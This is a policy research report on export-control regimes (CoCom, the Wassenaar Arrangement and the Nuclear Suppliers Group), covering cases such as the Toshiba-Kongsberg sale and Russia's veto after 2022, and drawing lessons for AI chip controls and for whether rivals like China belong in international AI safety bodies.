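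All CoCom members had to agree before an item went on a list, and a government that wanted to sell a listed item to a target state had to ask the others for an exception, which any of them could block. For roughly half of the dual-use goods, the less sensitive ones, each government could decide on sales itself. The committee could not punish anyone, and in practice each government decided whether to bring a sale before the others. The secretariat had about a dozen staff and a budget of around $500,000 a year.

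In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused at first because the presses might help Soviet aircraft makers, then relented because similar ones were available from France. CoCom turned the request down because France had never admitted to selling any. By then the Soviet Union already had French presses, and Cyril Bath, which had followed the rules, lost the business.

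China was also a target, at first through a related body called ChinCom, but its treatment later diverged from the Soviet Union's. Wrubel notes that in June 1983 the US Commerce Department moved China into the same export category as most non-communist countries, with easier terms for computers and microcircuits. China got these terms without joining CoCom. For members, relaxing controls on a target had an advantage over admitting it, because they could tighten the controls again if relations soured.

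### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

The best-documented leak from CoCom began in 1980, when Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB connections, sought machines that could cut quieter submarine propellers. A spy ring led by the American John Walker had warned Moscow that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. Tekmashimport approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow, which then approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba.

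CoCom's rules prohibited selling the Soviet bloc any machine tool that could move its cutter or the workpiece in three or more independent directions, called axes. The Soviet buyers wanted a nine-axis model, and in 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four of the two-storey machines for about $17 million. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, provided the computers that guided them and the software for designing propellers.

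Both companies lied to their own governments to get export licences. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry, MITI, that it was shipping a simpler, two-axis model to an electric utility in Leningrad, and Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its computers were for that model. Nobody at MITI questioned the application or noticed that the machines shipped did not match the licence. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, where Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to install them. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) lists a second sale, of four five-axis machines for $10.7 million, which Toshiba Machine disguised as drilling machines.

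Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts that Toshiba Machine had turned the Soviet buyers away, but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment in violation of CoCom's rules. A company that believes its competitors are cheating has little reason to comply, since it would lose sales without keeping the equipment from the buyer.

Western intelligence agencies apparently missed the sale until 1985, and accounts of how it came out conflict. In the Japanese version, the manager of Wako Koeki's Moscow office demanded money for his silence and wrote to CoCom when nobody paid. Pentagon officials said they had pieced it together from a series of clues. A Detroit newspaper made the sale public in April 1987. Toshiba claimed that few employees had known the machines' true capabilities, but the lawyer who led the company's own inquiry told The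 Christian Science Monitor that Toshiba Machine's top management had authorised the sales.

The sale involved no American goods or technology, so US export law did not apply. Washington instead threatened the companies' access to the American market and pressed their governments to act. Several members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios on the Capitol lawn. The Senate backed an amendment to ban imports from both groups for two to five years and exclude them from US government contracts, and Congress put a version of it into the 1988 trade act. American companies that depended on Toshiba's parts lobbied against the ban, and the Reagan administration also opposed it. In a September 1987 statement, the president argued that the real problem was weak national control systems, which allied governments had to fix (Reagan Library, 1987).

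Japan and Norway tightened their controls. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year, raised the maximum prison term for violations from three years to five and planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and began reviewing every licence Kongsberg had received since 1970. But CoCom left its members to enforce the same rules with very unequal resources. Norway had only six officials overseeing export licences at the time, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488.

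Accounts differ on how much the machines quieted Soviet submarines. One Pentagon official estimated that they saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 to $30 billion on anti-submarine warfare to compensate. Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate that NATO could once hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away, but now only from 10. Japan disputed the American view of the damage, and Wrubel writes that Soviet engineers had made advances of their own. King's College London found damage claims ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion.

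A range this wide suggests that nobody had a good measurement. The shipyard had installed only two of the nine-axis machines by December 1983, so the machines cannot explain why submarines finished before then were quieter. The larger estimates also measure the cost of regaining a lost advantage, rather than how much of the loss the machines caused.

### What the Farewell documents showed

The Toshiba machines were a small part of a much larger Soviet effort to acquire Western technology. The scale of that effort became clear in 1981, when Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom the French code-named Farewell, gave French intelligence about 4,000 KGB documents. President Mitterrand passed them to President Reagan. Weiss, who worked on technology policy in the White House at the time, writes in *The Farewell Dossier* (1996) that the KGB unit responsible had obtained between two-thirds and three-quarters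 of what Soviet officials had requested.

The US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) gives a lower figure: in the early 1980s, collectors met about a third of the more than 3,500 requests that the Soviet military industries made each year for particular Western equipment or documents. The department took the unmet requests as a sign that export controls, along with counterintelligence and company security, had some effect.

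These two figures may be compatible, because a request that went unmet in one year usually stayed on the list. If the collectors met a third of the outstanding requests each year, they would have met more than half of any year's requests within two years and about 70 percent within three. If so, the barriers typically delayed each Soviet acquisition by a year or two and rarely prevented it. But this calculation assumes that all requests were equally difficult, and the most valuable items may well have taken longer.

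Much of what the Soviet Union collected was beyond the control of any export regime. The Department of Defense estimated that about 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 documents the Soviet Union acquired each year were unclassified. Soviet engineers working on a space shuttle learned a great deal from reports NASA had made available. The AI equivalent would be published research and open-weight models.

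The members could also use the documents in ways that depended on keeping the Soviet Union out. Weiss proposed feeding the Soviet collectors genuine-looking goods that would later fail. By his account, the CIA and its partners supplied altered computer chips, flawed turbines for a gas pipeline and defective plans for chemical plants. NATO governments also used the documents to expel or expose about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. Weiss was describing the success of his own idea, so his account calls for some caution, but allies clearly could not have coordinated such a response in a committee with Soviet delegates.

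### Enforcement among friends

The worst quarrel among CoCom's members was over a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union. In 1982 it extended them to European companies supplying the pipeline, asserting the authority to apply US law to firms in other countries.

European governments told their companies to ignore the order and fulfil their contracts. Margaret Thatcher, usually a close ally of Reagan, complained that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend", and the British resented that the United States was still selling wheat to the Soviet Union. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the sanctions hardly affected the Soviet Union but did real damage to the alliance.

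The United States was also asking its allies to put a larger share of their trade at risk than it did itself. According to figures Wrubel cites, trade with the Eastern bloc made up 1.7 percent of American exports in the early 1980s, but between 2 and 6 percent of the total trade of the larger European countries. The United States also controlled more goods than CoCom required. Only 124 of the 214 categories on its list matched CoCom's.

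The United States did not always push for strict controls. In the 1970s, when the superpowers were trying to improve relations, members' requests for exceptions rose into the thousands each year. One exception allowed the American company Bryant Grinder to sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, and the sale probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. As the United States asked for more exceptions, the other members did too.

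Neutral countries could also undermine the controls by selling the goods that members withheld, or by serving as a route for members' goods. Washington made separate agreements with the important suppliers among them, beginning with Sweden and Switzerland and later including Austria, Finland and South Korea. This made them something like adherents. Some gaps remained, and in 1989 Wrubel still described Sweden, Switzerland and Austria as important routes for diverted goods. But the agreements show that a denial regime can bring in suppliers without giving each one a veto.

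### How much delay, and at what cost?

Estimates of CoCom's effect are mostly expert judgements, since nobody can observe how the Soviet Union would have done without it. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The economist Philip Hanson, who studied how Soviet industries used Western technology, thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. Lind and Mastanduno also cite a Pentagon calculation, based on the Farewell documents, that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, while CoCom was in force.

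The Soviet economy may have held the country back more than the controls did. Factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk new methods, and by the time engineers had copied a Western design, it was often out of date. Hanson found one chemical plant whose managers made a British supplier rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns counterclockwise. A country that struggles to use the technology it has will fall behind with or without export controls, so the Soviet lag is poor evidence of how well the controls worked.

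Large computers are a better case for the controls. In 1974 the Nixon administration loosened the limits on less powerful machines but kept the ban on exporting the largest ones, which were useful for designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes. Weiss, who ran the study behind this policy, writes that Soviet collectors never obtained a supercomputer design and that Soviet engineers could not build such a machine themselves. Export bans may work best on products like these, which are complicated, come from few suppliers and are hard to copy from a stolen sample.

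*Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 report from the US National Academies, estimated the direct short-term cost of export controls to the American economy in 1985 at about $9.3 billion, along with 188,000 lost jobs. The dollar figure includes lost sales, companies' administrative costs and forgone research. The estimate covers all American controls, many of which went beyond CoCom's, so it overstates what CoCom cost the United States. It also leaves out other members' losses and the political damage from disputes like the one over the pipeline.

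### The chip controls on China

The closest successor to CoCom in AI is the set of controls that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands maintain on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. No committee coordinates these controls. Instead, the United States writes its own rules and then negotiates with each partner separately. Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom for this effort: the list of controlled goods tends to grow, the target finds ways around the controls, and the partners quarrel.

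The list did grow at first. The Biden administration had promised strict controls on a few technologies (a "small yard" with a "high fence"), but it expanded the chip rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024, when it added high-bandwidth memory and 24 types of chipmaking equipment. The second Trump administration tightened the rules further in April 2025, but by August it had allowed some of the newly restricted sales, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions on critical minerals. So a government can also shrink the list when it wants something else from the target.

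There is ample evidence of leakage. Lind and Mastanduno cite a *Financial Times* investigation from July 2025 that found $1 billion worth of smuggled Nvidia chips in China. Buyers there had also used shell companies in places such as Singapore and India. Officials told researchers that such a company could take days to set up and years to expose. Some of the largest gaps were legal. Chinese companies ordered more than $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips for 2023 and 2024, stocking up on versions designed to fall just below the American limits. They could also rent the restricted chips from cloud providers. Because Washington announced its rules before its partners did, Chinese firms also had time to stockpile chipmaking machines.

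China is also much better than the Soviet Union was at using the technology it gets. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, has produced advanced chips with older lithography machines, though a smaller share of its chips are usable than at its Taiwanese competitor TSMC. Lind and Mastanduno suggest that the controls may even be speeding up Chinese innovation, citing the efficient training of DeepSeek-R1. This is possible, but the evidence is weak, because DeepSeek did a lot with limited hardware but might have done more with better hardware.

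Relations between the partners are strained, as they were in CoCom. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands had agreed to limit its exports only "under significant duress". China is the largest trading partner of Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals that their industries need. The Soviet Union had no comparable leverage. Lind and Mastanduno therefore advise against building a formal new CoCom, which would force these countries to choose sides openly.

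The San Francisco Declaration, which ten governments signed in November 2026 under the Pax Silica initiative, is a cautious step in that direction. It brings in countries through which chips could travel to China, such as Singapore, India and the United Arab Emirates, much as Washington's Cold War agreements brought in the neutrals. But the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, did not sign. Both are main suppliers, so the existing arrangements with their governments probably still matter more.

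### The case for delay

Defenders of export controls can reply that controls can be useful even if some technology gets through. If CoCom kept Soviet electronics even two years further behind, NATO had better weapons for two more years. The historian Chris Miller makes a modest version of this claim about China, that good controls can "throw sand in the gears".

Lind and Mastanduno quote one expert's estimate that a Chinese company might need 3,000 of the permitted H800 chips to match 1,000 of the restricted H100s. Suppose, as an illustration, that this triples the cost of training a model, and that each year better methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of ability. A Chinese company with the same budget as an American one would reach that level about 19 months later. If costs halved every six months, the delay would be under ten months. If the Chinese government paid for three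 times as much hardware, there might be no delay.

Whether a delay of that length is worthwhile depends on what the leading states do with the time. During the Cold War, CoCom's members could put better submarines and aircraft into service before the other side caught up. For a delay to improve AI safety, the leading states would have to use it to make their own systems safer or to negotiate limits while they were still ahead. If they only use it to race each other, the controls may change who builds a dangerous system first without making it less likely that someone does.

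### What this means for AI safety bodies

CoCom's history provides good evidence about denying technology to a rival, but almost none about mutual restraint. CoCom never asked the Soviet Union to limit anything, so its history cannot show whether a restraint agreement works better with a rival inside or outside. It also could not have admitted the Soviet Union, because a Soviet delegate could have vetoed every addition to the export control lists.

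While CoCom operated, the superpowers negotiated restraint elsewhere, mainly in bilateral arms control talks. Lind and Mastanduno report that some State Department officials favoured easing technology controls to encourage Soviet agreement on arms. Denial can therefore give a government something to offer in return for a rival's restraint. However, each concession gives the rival some of the technology that the controls were meant to withhold, and allies who gave up sales to support the controls may question whether doing so was worthwhile.

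CoCom's record suggests that a body like Pax Silica, which has good reason to exclude China, should worry most about whether its own members enforce its controls. The Toshiba sale went ahead because two member governments failed to check what their companies were shipping. A small, well-funded group whose members all inspect exports seriously might do better than a large one with rules that half its members can't enforce.

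The same record gives little reason to exclude China from a body that compares test methods or negotiates limits on dangerous models. Difficulty would arise if that body also tried to deny China technology. If the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, for example, began to share intelligence on chip smuggling, it could no longer admit China for any purpose. Governments that may one day want China's agreement on safety therefore have a reason to keep their export controls in a separate institution.

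## What happened when the Wassenaar Arrangement admitted Russia?

The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate their export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods, replaced CoCom in 1996. Russia was one of its 33 founders, although CoCom's main target had been the Soviet Union. For about 25 years the members, including Russia, regularly agreed on changes to their control lists. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has vetoed several additions, and the other members cannot expel it. Many of them have responded by adopting the blocked controls in their own laws.

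### How Russia got in

CoCom's members agreed in November 1993 to close it and set up a successor. Lipson (1999), in *The Reincarnation of CoCom*, explains that they worried about competitiveness in a globalising economy and felt the United States dominated the committee. American officials thought the embargo was holding back market reform in Russia and the conversion of its arms factories. The 1991 Gulf War had also shown how far Iraq had advanced its weapons programmes, and governments now worried more about a few smaller states than about Moscow.

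The new arrangement's founders mainly wanted to keep weapons and technology from Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, but Russia could sell those countries whatever the West refused to. Russia had already signed contracts to supply Iran with Kilo-class submarines, T-72 tanks and fighter aircraft.

The United States demanded that Russia give up these sales, and the talks deadlocked over them in December 1994. American negotiators reportedly pressed to start without Russia. The Europeans refused because they thought the arrangement needed Russia to be effective or legitimate. They and Japan were willing to admit Russia first and settle the Iran question later. The United States accepted Russian participation in June 1995. By then less than six months of the scheduled talks remained, so Russia had only a limited part in writing the rules.

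What Russia conceded is less clear. Ford (2022), a former US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, writes in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* that Moscow overcame American reluctance by agreeing not to sell Iran equipment for reprocessing plutonium. That promise alone would not have stopped the sales of submarines and tanks, so either Russia also promised something about conventional arms or the United States settled for less than it had asked for.

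Russia's admission was also part of an effort to draw it closer to the West. James Lewis, in CSIS's *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime*, recalls that the founders took a "big tent" approach for political reasons connected with NATO's expansion. He compares this approach with US-Russian cooperation in space, which brought Russia income and kept its engineers from working for Iran or China. Ford adds that Western governments hoped membership would accustom the formerly communist states to liberal democratic norms.

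The first plenary meeting, in April 1996, nearly broke down over how much Russia would tell the others. Members were to report exports they had refused, and to give notice if they later approved an "undercut", a sale that another member had refused. Russia wanted to give this notice only after completing the sale, when it would be too late to object. One report at the time claimed that Moscow wanted to use other countries' refusals as leads for its own exporters. Each refusal identifies a buyer who still wants the product. The United States would not set up the secretariat until Russia gave way, which it did in July.

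### The rules, compared with CoCom's

The founders set the entry criteria in September 1994. A candidate had to make or export relevant goods, have adequate export controls, adhere to the main nonproliferation agreements, and follow responsible export policies towards the four "pariah" states. Every existing member also had to agree, so a state could meet all the criteria and still fail to get in. Russia asked the others to admit Belarus and Kazakhstan, but neither is a member today.

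The arrangement has grown from 33 to 42 members. India, the newest member, joined at the end of 2017, although it has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The members evidently apply the criteria with the latitude that Davis describes.

Wassenaar has a munitions list and a dual-use list, and marks some dual-use goods as sensitive or very sensitive. Members agree to control the listed goods, but each government decides for itself whether to license a particular export.

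| | CoCom | Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The Soviet bloc and other communist states | No state named in the founding documents |
| Members | 17 at the end, all US allies | 42, including Russia and India |
| Entry | Closed to the states it targeted | Open to any state that meets the criteria, if all members agree |
| Changing the lists | Consensus | Consensus |
| Selling a listed item | For the more sensitive goods, any member could block a sale to a target | Each government decides, and no other can block it |
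| Notice of sales | Before a sale to a target | For undercuts, within 60 days of approving the licence |
| Publicity | Secret lists | Lists published online |
| Legal basis | Informal, no treaty | Informal, no treaty |

The founders therefore dropped the veto over sales but kept the veto over the lists. This combination is awkward for a body that includes a rival, because Russia could block additions to the lists and still sell any listed item over the other members' objections.

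Many American allies had disliked CoCom's veto over sales, and Lipson suggests that its absence from Wassenaar could count as their success in avoiding US domination. Russia was not the main reason it disappeared. In 2018 the Dutch company ASML received a Chinese order for an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which makes the most advanced chips. The machine was on Wassenaar's control list, but without a veto Wassenaar could not block the sale, so the US government reportedly lobbied the Dutch to refuse a licence.

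The exchange of information started slowly. Only half the members submitted data on dual-use exports in the first round, in September 1996. Some had warned that they wouldn't be ready by then, and participation was much better the following March.

### Why China stayed outside

A diplomatic source in Vienna told the South China Morning Post that China has never applied to join (The Star, *Wassenaar Arrangement*, 2026). China held five rounds of talks with the arrangement, the last in 2008, and still attends briefings for non-members.

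According to Ford, Western governments kept China out in the 1990s mainly because of its human rights record after the Tiananmen massacre and its sales of missile and nuclear technology to pariah states. They did not yet see it as a serious competitor. The members never fully agreed about excluding China. At a US Senate hearing in April 2000, William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, testified that some members wanted China to join and regarded it as "an important market, not a threat". He himself thought China did not yet meet international norms on arms sales and nonproliferation.

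China did apply to a sister body, the Missile Technology Control Regime, in 2004, but the members did not admit it. The Star cites a 2015 Saferworld report that found a sense among Chinese policy elites that China was unlikely to apply to Wassenaar until it got into the missile regime. So China may have stayed out of Wassenaar because it expected to be refused, much as a fear of being turned away may have delayed its AI safety institute.

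Even so, China has copied parts of Wassenaar's lists. Its Justice Ministry said in 2024 that some of the dual-use items China controls, including drones, came from them. China could do this without being a member because the lists are public. But it has no vote on the lists, and its foreign ministry still complains that the arrangement is not inclusive or transparent enough.

### The veto after 2022

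*Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, reports that a Russian veto prevented agreement on several additions to the control lists, but that members still made small updates. The December 2025 plenary fits this description. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members updated or clarified entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. They scheduled the next plenary, which marks the arrangement's thirtieth anniversary, for December 2026.

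The chair's statement covers only what the members agreed on, so the best evidence of what Russia blocked is what others later adopted without it. In September 2025 the European Commission added items to the EU's control list that Russia had kept off Wassenaar's. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that the update covered quantum computers, equipment for making and testing semiconductors, advanced computing chips and high-temperature coatings. Some of the additions came from other export control regimes, so Russia did not necessarily block all of them. Wassenaar could still maintain its existing lists, including entries for parachutes and underwater lights, but it struggled to add the technologies that matter most for AI.

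The veto had effects beyond Wassenaar because many members had tied their own laws to its lists. Two American export control specialists, Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein, explained in the trade journal WorldECR (2022) that most US allies had little legal authority to control goods that were not on a regime's list. Russia could keep a German or Japanese ministry from controlling an item by blocking its addition to the list, at least until the country changed its law.

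Members may also have become less open with one another, though they have not said so. According to the chair's statement, they continued to exchange information in 2025 on arms transfers and on risky flows to conflict areas. The rules call for reports on exports to non-members, so members need not report a refusal to sell to a Russian company. However, Western components also reach Russia's weapons makers through traders in places such as Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. If a member refuses a licence to one of these traders and reports the refusal, Russia learns that the member has noticed its supplier. Members therefore have a strong reason not to report such cases.

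Wassenaar makes all decisions by consensus and has no procedure for removing a member against its will, so Russia would have to agree to its own expulsion. In January 2024, American and European officials discussed excluding Russia or carrying on without it, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). Nearly two years later, Russia was still on the official list of members.

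### Going around Russia

The sanctions that followed the invasion showed that allied governments could coordinate controls outside the old regimes, and several began to do so for items on which Wassenaar members could not agree. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden among the EU states that adopted national lists covering emerging technologies.

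Because these national lists differed in wording and coverage, a company in a country that controlled an item could move it to an EU country that did not and export it from there, a practice the Commission calls forum shopping. One common list would close the gap, but the Commission believed it had no authority to write one independently of the international regimes, except for surveillance technology. The member states solved this problem by committing themselves to the blocked controls. They endorsed the new commitments unanimously in May 2025, according to the compliance site ChemRadar. The Commission then added them to the EU list, and the update took effect on 15 November 2025, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

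In September 2026 the Commission issued another such update, which includes equipment for inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, single-wafer cleaning equipment, and more advanced computing chips. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the update combined agreed changes from three regimes with "additional commitments" that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar.

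SIPRI notes that the controls these governments adopted covered items that members had already proposed and discussed at Wassenaar. The arrangement still serves as a place to draft controls, even when it cannot adopt them. But the process is slow, and the EU's first update of this kind came more than three years after the invasion. A Russian delegation could also see which technologies the other members were planning to control.

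### How much of the weakness is Russia's doing?

Ford argues that, as a member, Russia can use the consensus rule to keep Wassenaar from adapting. As a result, the members can't add controls on new technologies quickly enough, and they struggle to loosen old controls on weapons that smaller countries need to defend themselves. He also points out that Wassenaar was designed on the assumption that its members would trade fairly freely with each other, which helps a hostile member obtain technology. He would supplement Wassenaar with smaller groups of like-minded states.

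Wolf and Weinstein want a new regime of "techno-democracies" alongside the existing ones. Its members would control technology for purposes outside Wassenaar's mandate, such as countering China's attempts to dominate key industries or preventing human rights abuses. In return, members would remove many of the controls on trade among themselves, which would make the regime a club in the economists' sense.

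Russia's later conduct supports the critics on another point. The United States had opposed Russia's entry mainly because of its dealings with Iran. According to the diplomat de Salazar Serantes (2024) in *Multilateral export controls*, Russia has exchanged weapons and sensitive technology with both Iran and North Korea since 2022. The promise Russia made to gain entry has not prevented this, and the other members can no longer threaten to keep it out.

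Molnár (2026), who heads Wassenaar's secretariat, defends the arrangement in *General Debate Statement*, calling its lists "a global standard" and a public good that any country can use. Molnár adds that it holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries. De Salazar Serantes, who has attended more than 30 plenaries of export control regimes, thinks that consensus gives the regimes' guidelines more legitimacy. He also thinks Western states will still need to negotiate with Russia and China as suppliers, and warns that excluded suppliers may build a parallel market with its own rules. Yet he concludes that political quarrels and competing commercial interests often outweigh the benefits of including everyone. In his experience, delegations spend nearly half their time negotiating a two-page public statement.

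The wide use of the lists is an achievement, but it is weaker evidence for admitting rivals than it seems. China adopted items from them without being a member, so publication mattered more than membership. Russia's part in writing the lists may have made them more acceptable to countries that distrust the West, though nobody has shown that it did.

Russia's membership is probably the main reason the additions were blocked. All of the 27 EU states except Cyprus belong to Wassenaar, and they agreed unanimously on controls that Russia had vetoed. The Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological materials, has about as many members as Wassenaar and also decides by consensus, but it includes neither Russia nor China. De Salazar Serantes considers it more efficient for that reason. The comparison is imperfect, because treaties ban chemical and biological weapons and give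 the Australia Group a clearer common purpose. Even so, a consensus rule with about 40 members does not by itself produce deadlock.

A rival's membership does not by itself explain the deadlock, since Wassenaar kept updating its control lists for many years while Russia was a member. The deadlock required both a consensus rule and a member whose interests had come to conflict sharply with the others'. The founders could not have known in 1995 that Russia would invade Ukraine, but they accepted a rule that left them no remedy if relations broke down.

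Wassenaar's other weaknesses have less to do with Russia. At the 1996 plenary, France and Germany resisted naming even Iran and Iraq as targets. Under its founding text, the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Casey reports that some members of the US Congress soon doubted whether it could coordinate controls aimed at particular countries. If Russia left, the lists could grow faster, but members would still be unable to block one another's sales, and the allies would still disagree about China. A new regime might have the same problem. Lewis, who favours a smaller membership, cautions that European governments do not share the goal of preserving America's technological lead.

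An AI body that included China and kept a list of dangerous capabilities by consensus might likewise work well for years and then stop adding to the list during a crisis, when its members most needed to. Members could limit the damage by keeping their own laws independent of the common list, so that they could act on blocked proposals at home. This works for denying technology to other countries, because the United States, Japan and the Netherlands can withhold chipmaking equipment without Russia's consent. It would do much less for mutual restraint, because a limit that China had vetoed would not bind Chinese developers.

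## How did the Nuclear Suppliers Group work with rivals inside it?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates its members' controls on nuclear exports to keep trade in civilian nuclear technology from helping more countries build weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the seven states that founded it in 1975, and China joined in 2004. In the 1970s, France, an American ally, did more than the Soviet Union to hold back stricter rules. The members adopted those rules in 1992. Since then, Russia and China have each sold nuclear goods to a favoured customer under disputed exceptions, and the United States has obtained an exemption for India.

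### Seven suppliers in London

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water. Exporters already had a forum, the Zangger Committee, which listed equipment that a country should receive only under international inspection. But the list did not cover technology. The committee also worked under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which France had refused to sign, so France could make sales that other exporters would refuse.

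Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, chose a discreet meeting of the most advanced suppliers over a large public conference. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) shows that his advisers took Soviet participation for granted. They were less sure how the Soviets would react to being the only communist government among American allies, and considered promising that Soviet allies could join later. By December 1974, the Soviet Union had agreed to attend, ahead of France, West Germany and Japan.

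France was harder to persuade, and West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without it. French officials feared being outvoted and feared that developing countries would see the group as a cartel. Kissinger assured the French foreign minister that the group would decide by consensus, meet in confidence and leave existing contracts alone. The consensus rule was therefore a concession to an ally, and it later gave Russia and China vetoes.

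The seven governments (Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany) met in London in April 1975. Elliott and Lodal, two National Security Council aides, told Kissinger in a memorandum that the seven generally agreed on the basic conditions of sale. A buyer would have to promise not to make explosives with what it bought, guard it, and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would also have to impose the same conditions on anyone it resold to.

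The group's members disagreed about how far inspections should reach. Canada wanted "full-scope safeguards", under which a buyer opens all its nuclear facilities to the IAEA, including those it built itself. France would accept inspections only of what the supplier had sold, because it thought full-scope safeguards amounted to imposing the NPT on countries that had not signed it. In 1977 Britain and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a text requiring full-scope safeguards. According to Nonproarchive's *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023), which summarises a British file, most delegations supported the proposal but the French did not.

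### Why the superpowers could agree

The United States and the Soviet Union had both learned that a supplier acting alone could not control a determined buyer. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) describes how India played them against each other. In 1955 the head of India's atomic programme accepted an invitation to Moscow just as the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials then told the Americans how generous the Soviet terms were. American companies eventually won the contract for India's first nuclear power stations, and India got better financing and looser conditions. A suppliers' agreement without the Soviet Union would have left India and others free to do this again.

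The Soviet Union also gave up little by agreeing. It wasn't yet a major nuclear exporter, and its export policy was already strict. *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, by William Potter and Sarah Bidgood (War on the Rocks, 2018), quotes an American official who could find "no export areas" where Soviet policy was less restrictive than Washington's.

The buyers they had in mind were third parties, including some of the superpowers' own allies. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) traces the superpowers' cooperation to their early experience of nuclear weapons spreading, which had disrupted relations within each alliance. The guidelines of the 1970s applied only to exports to states without nuclear weapons, so neither superpower had to give up any of its own weapons. *Finally a functional regime* (Ian Stewart, 2025) found that one of Britain's stated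 aims in the talks was to leave its own status as a nuclear weapon state unaffected.

The two governments also cooperated outside the group. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The United States confirmed this independently, and Western pressure stopped the preparations, although South Africa still went on to build six bombs. The two governments also held consultations on nonproliferation every six months from the mid-1970s to the late 1980s, as Potter (2009) recalls, and their cooperation continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

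### Fourteen years without a meeting

The group published its guidelines through the IAEA in February 1978, on behalf of fifteen governments. The guidelines required inspections of the listed goods a supplier sold and called for "restraint" in selling enrichment or reprocessing plants, which produce the enriched uranium or separated plutonium that a bomb needs. They did not require full-scope safeguards or cover dual-use goods.

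The full group had already stopped meeting in September 1977 and did not meet again until March 1991. Stewart attributes the gap mainly to France's refusal to accept full-scope safeguards and to the Carter administration's decision to pursue its concerns about reprocessing in a separate international study. The Soviet Union, Britain and West Germany had wanted more meetings.

The gap mattered in Pakistan's case. By 1976 British officials had learned that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters. These electrical devices have many ordinary uses, but some can drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and no common control list covered them. Britain restricted its own exports and in 1978 began asking other governments to do the same, starting with the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland. It did not ask the Soviet Union because British officials worried that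 Moscow might exploit the request politically and that Pakistan might move closer to the Soviet Union. France also preferred informal contacts to approaches through the group.

Stewart thinks the group would probably have become a key forum for controlling such goods if it had kept meeting. That seems likely for drafting a common list, but less likely for sharing intelligence about a particular buyer. The United States was reluctant to invite Brazil into the group, partly because the Soviet Union would then have access to American discussions with Brazil. Soviet membership made the group less useful for some conversations, even when the superpowers agreed on the aim.

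### The rules since 1992

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors and governments learned that Iraq had used imported dual-use goods in a secret nuclear weapons programme. France was also changing its position and would join the NPT in August 1992. At its Warsaw meeting that spring, the group made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons, with exceptions for reactor safety and existing contracts. It also adopted a second set of guidelines, for dual-use goods.

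The guidelines are voluntary. Each government writes them into its own law and decides on its own exports. The group has no secretariat, and Japan's mission in Vienna handles the paperwork. Reitmann (2025) points out in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* that the group does not check whether members apply the guidelines correctly.

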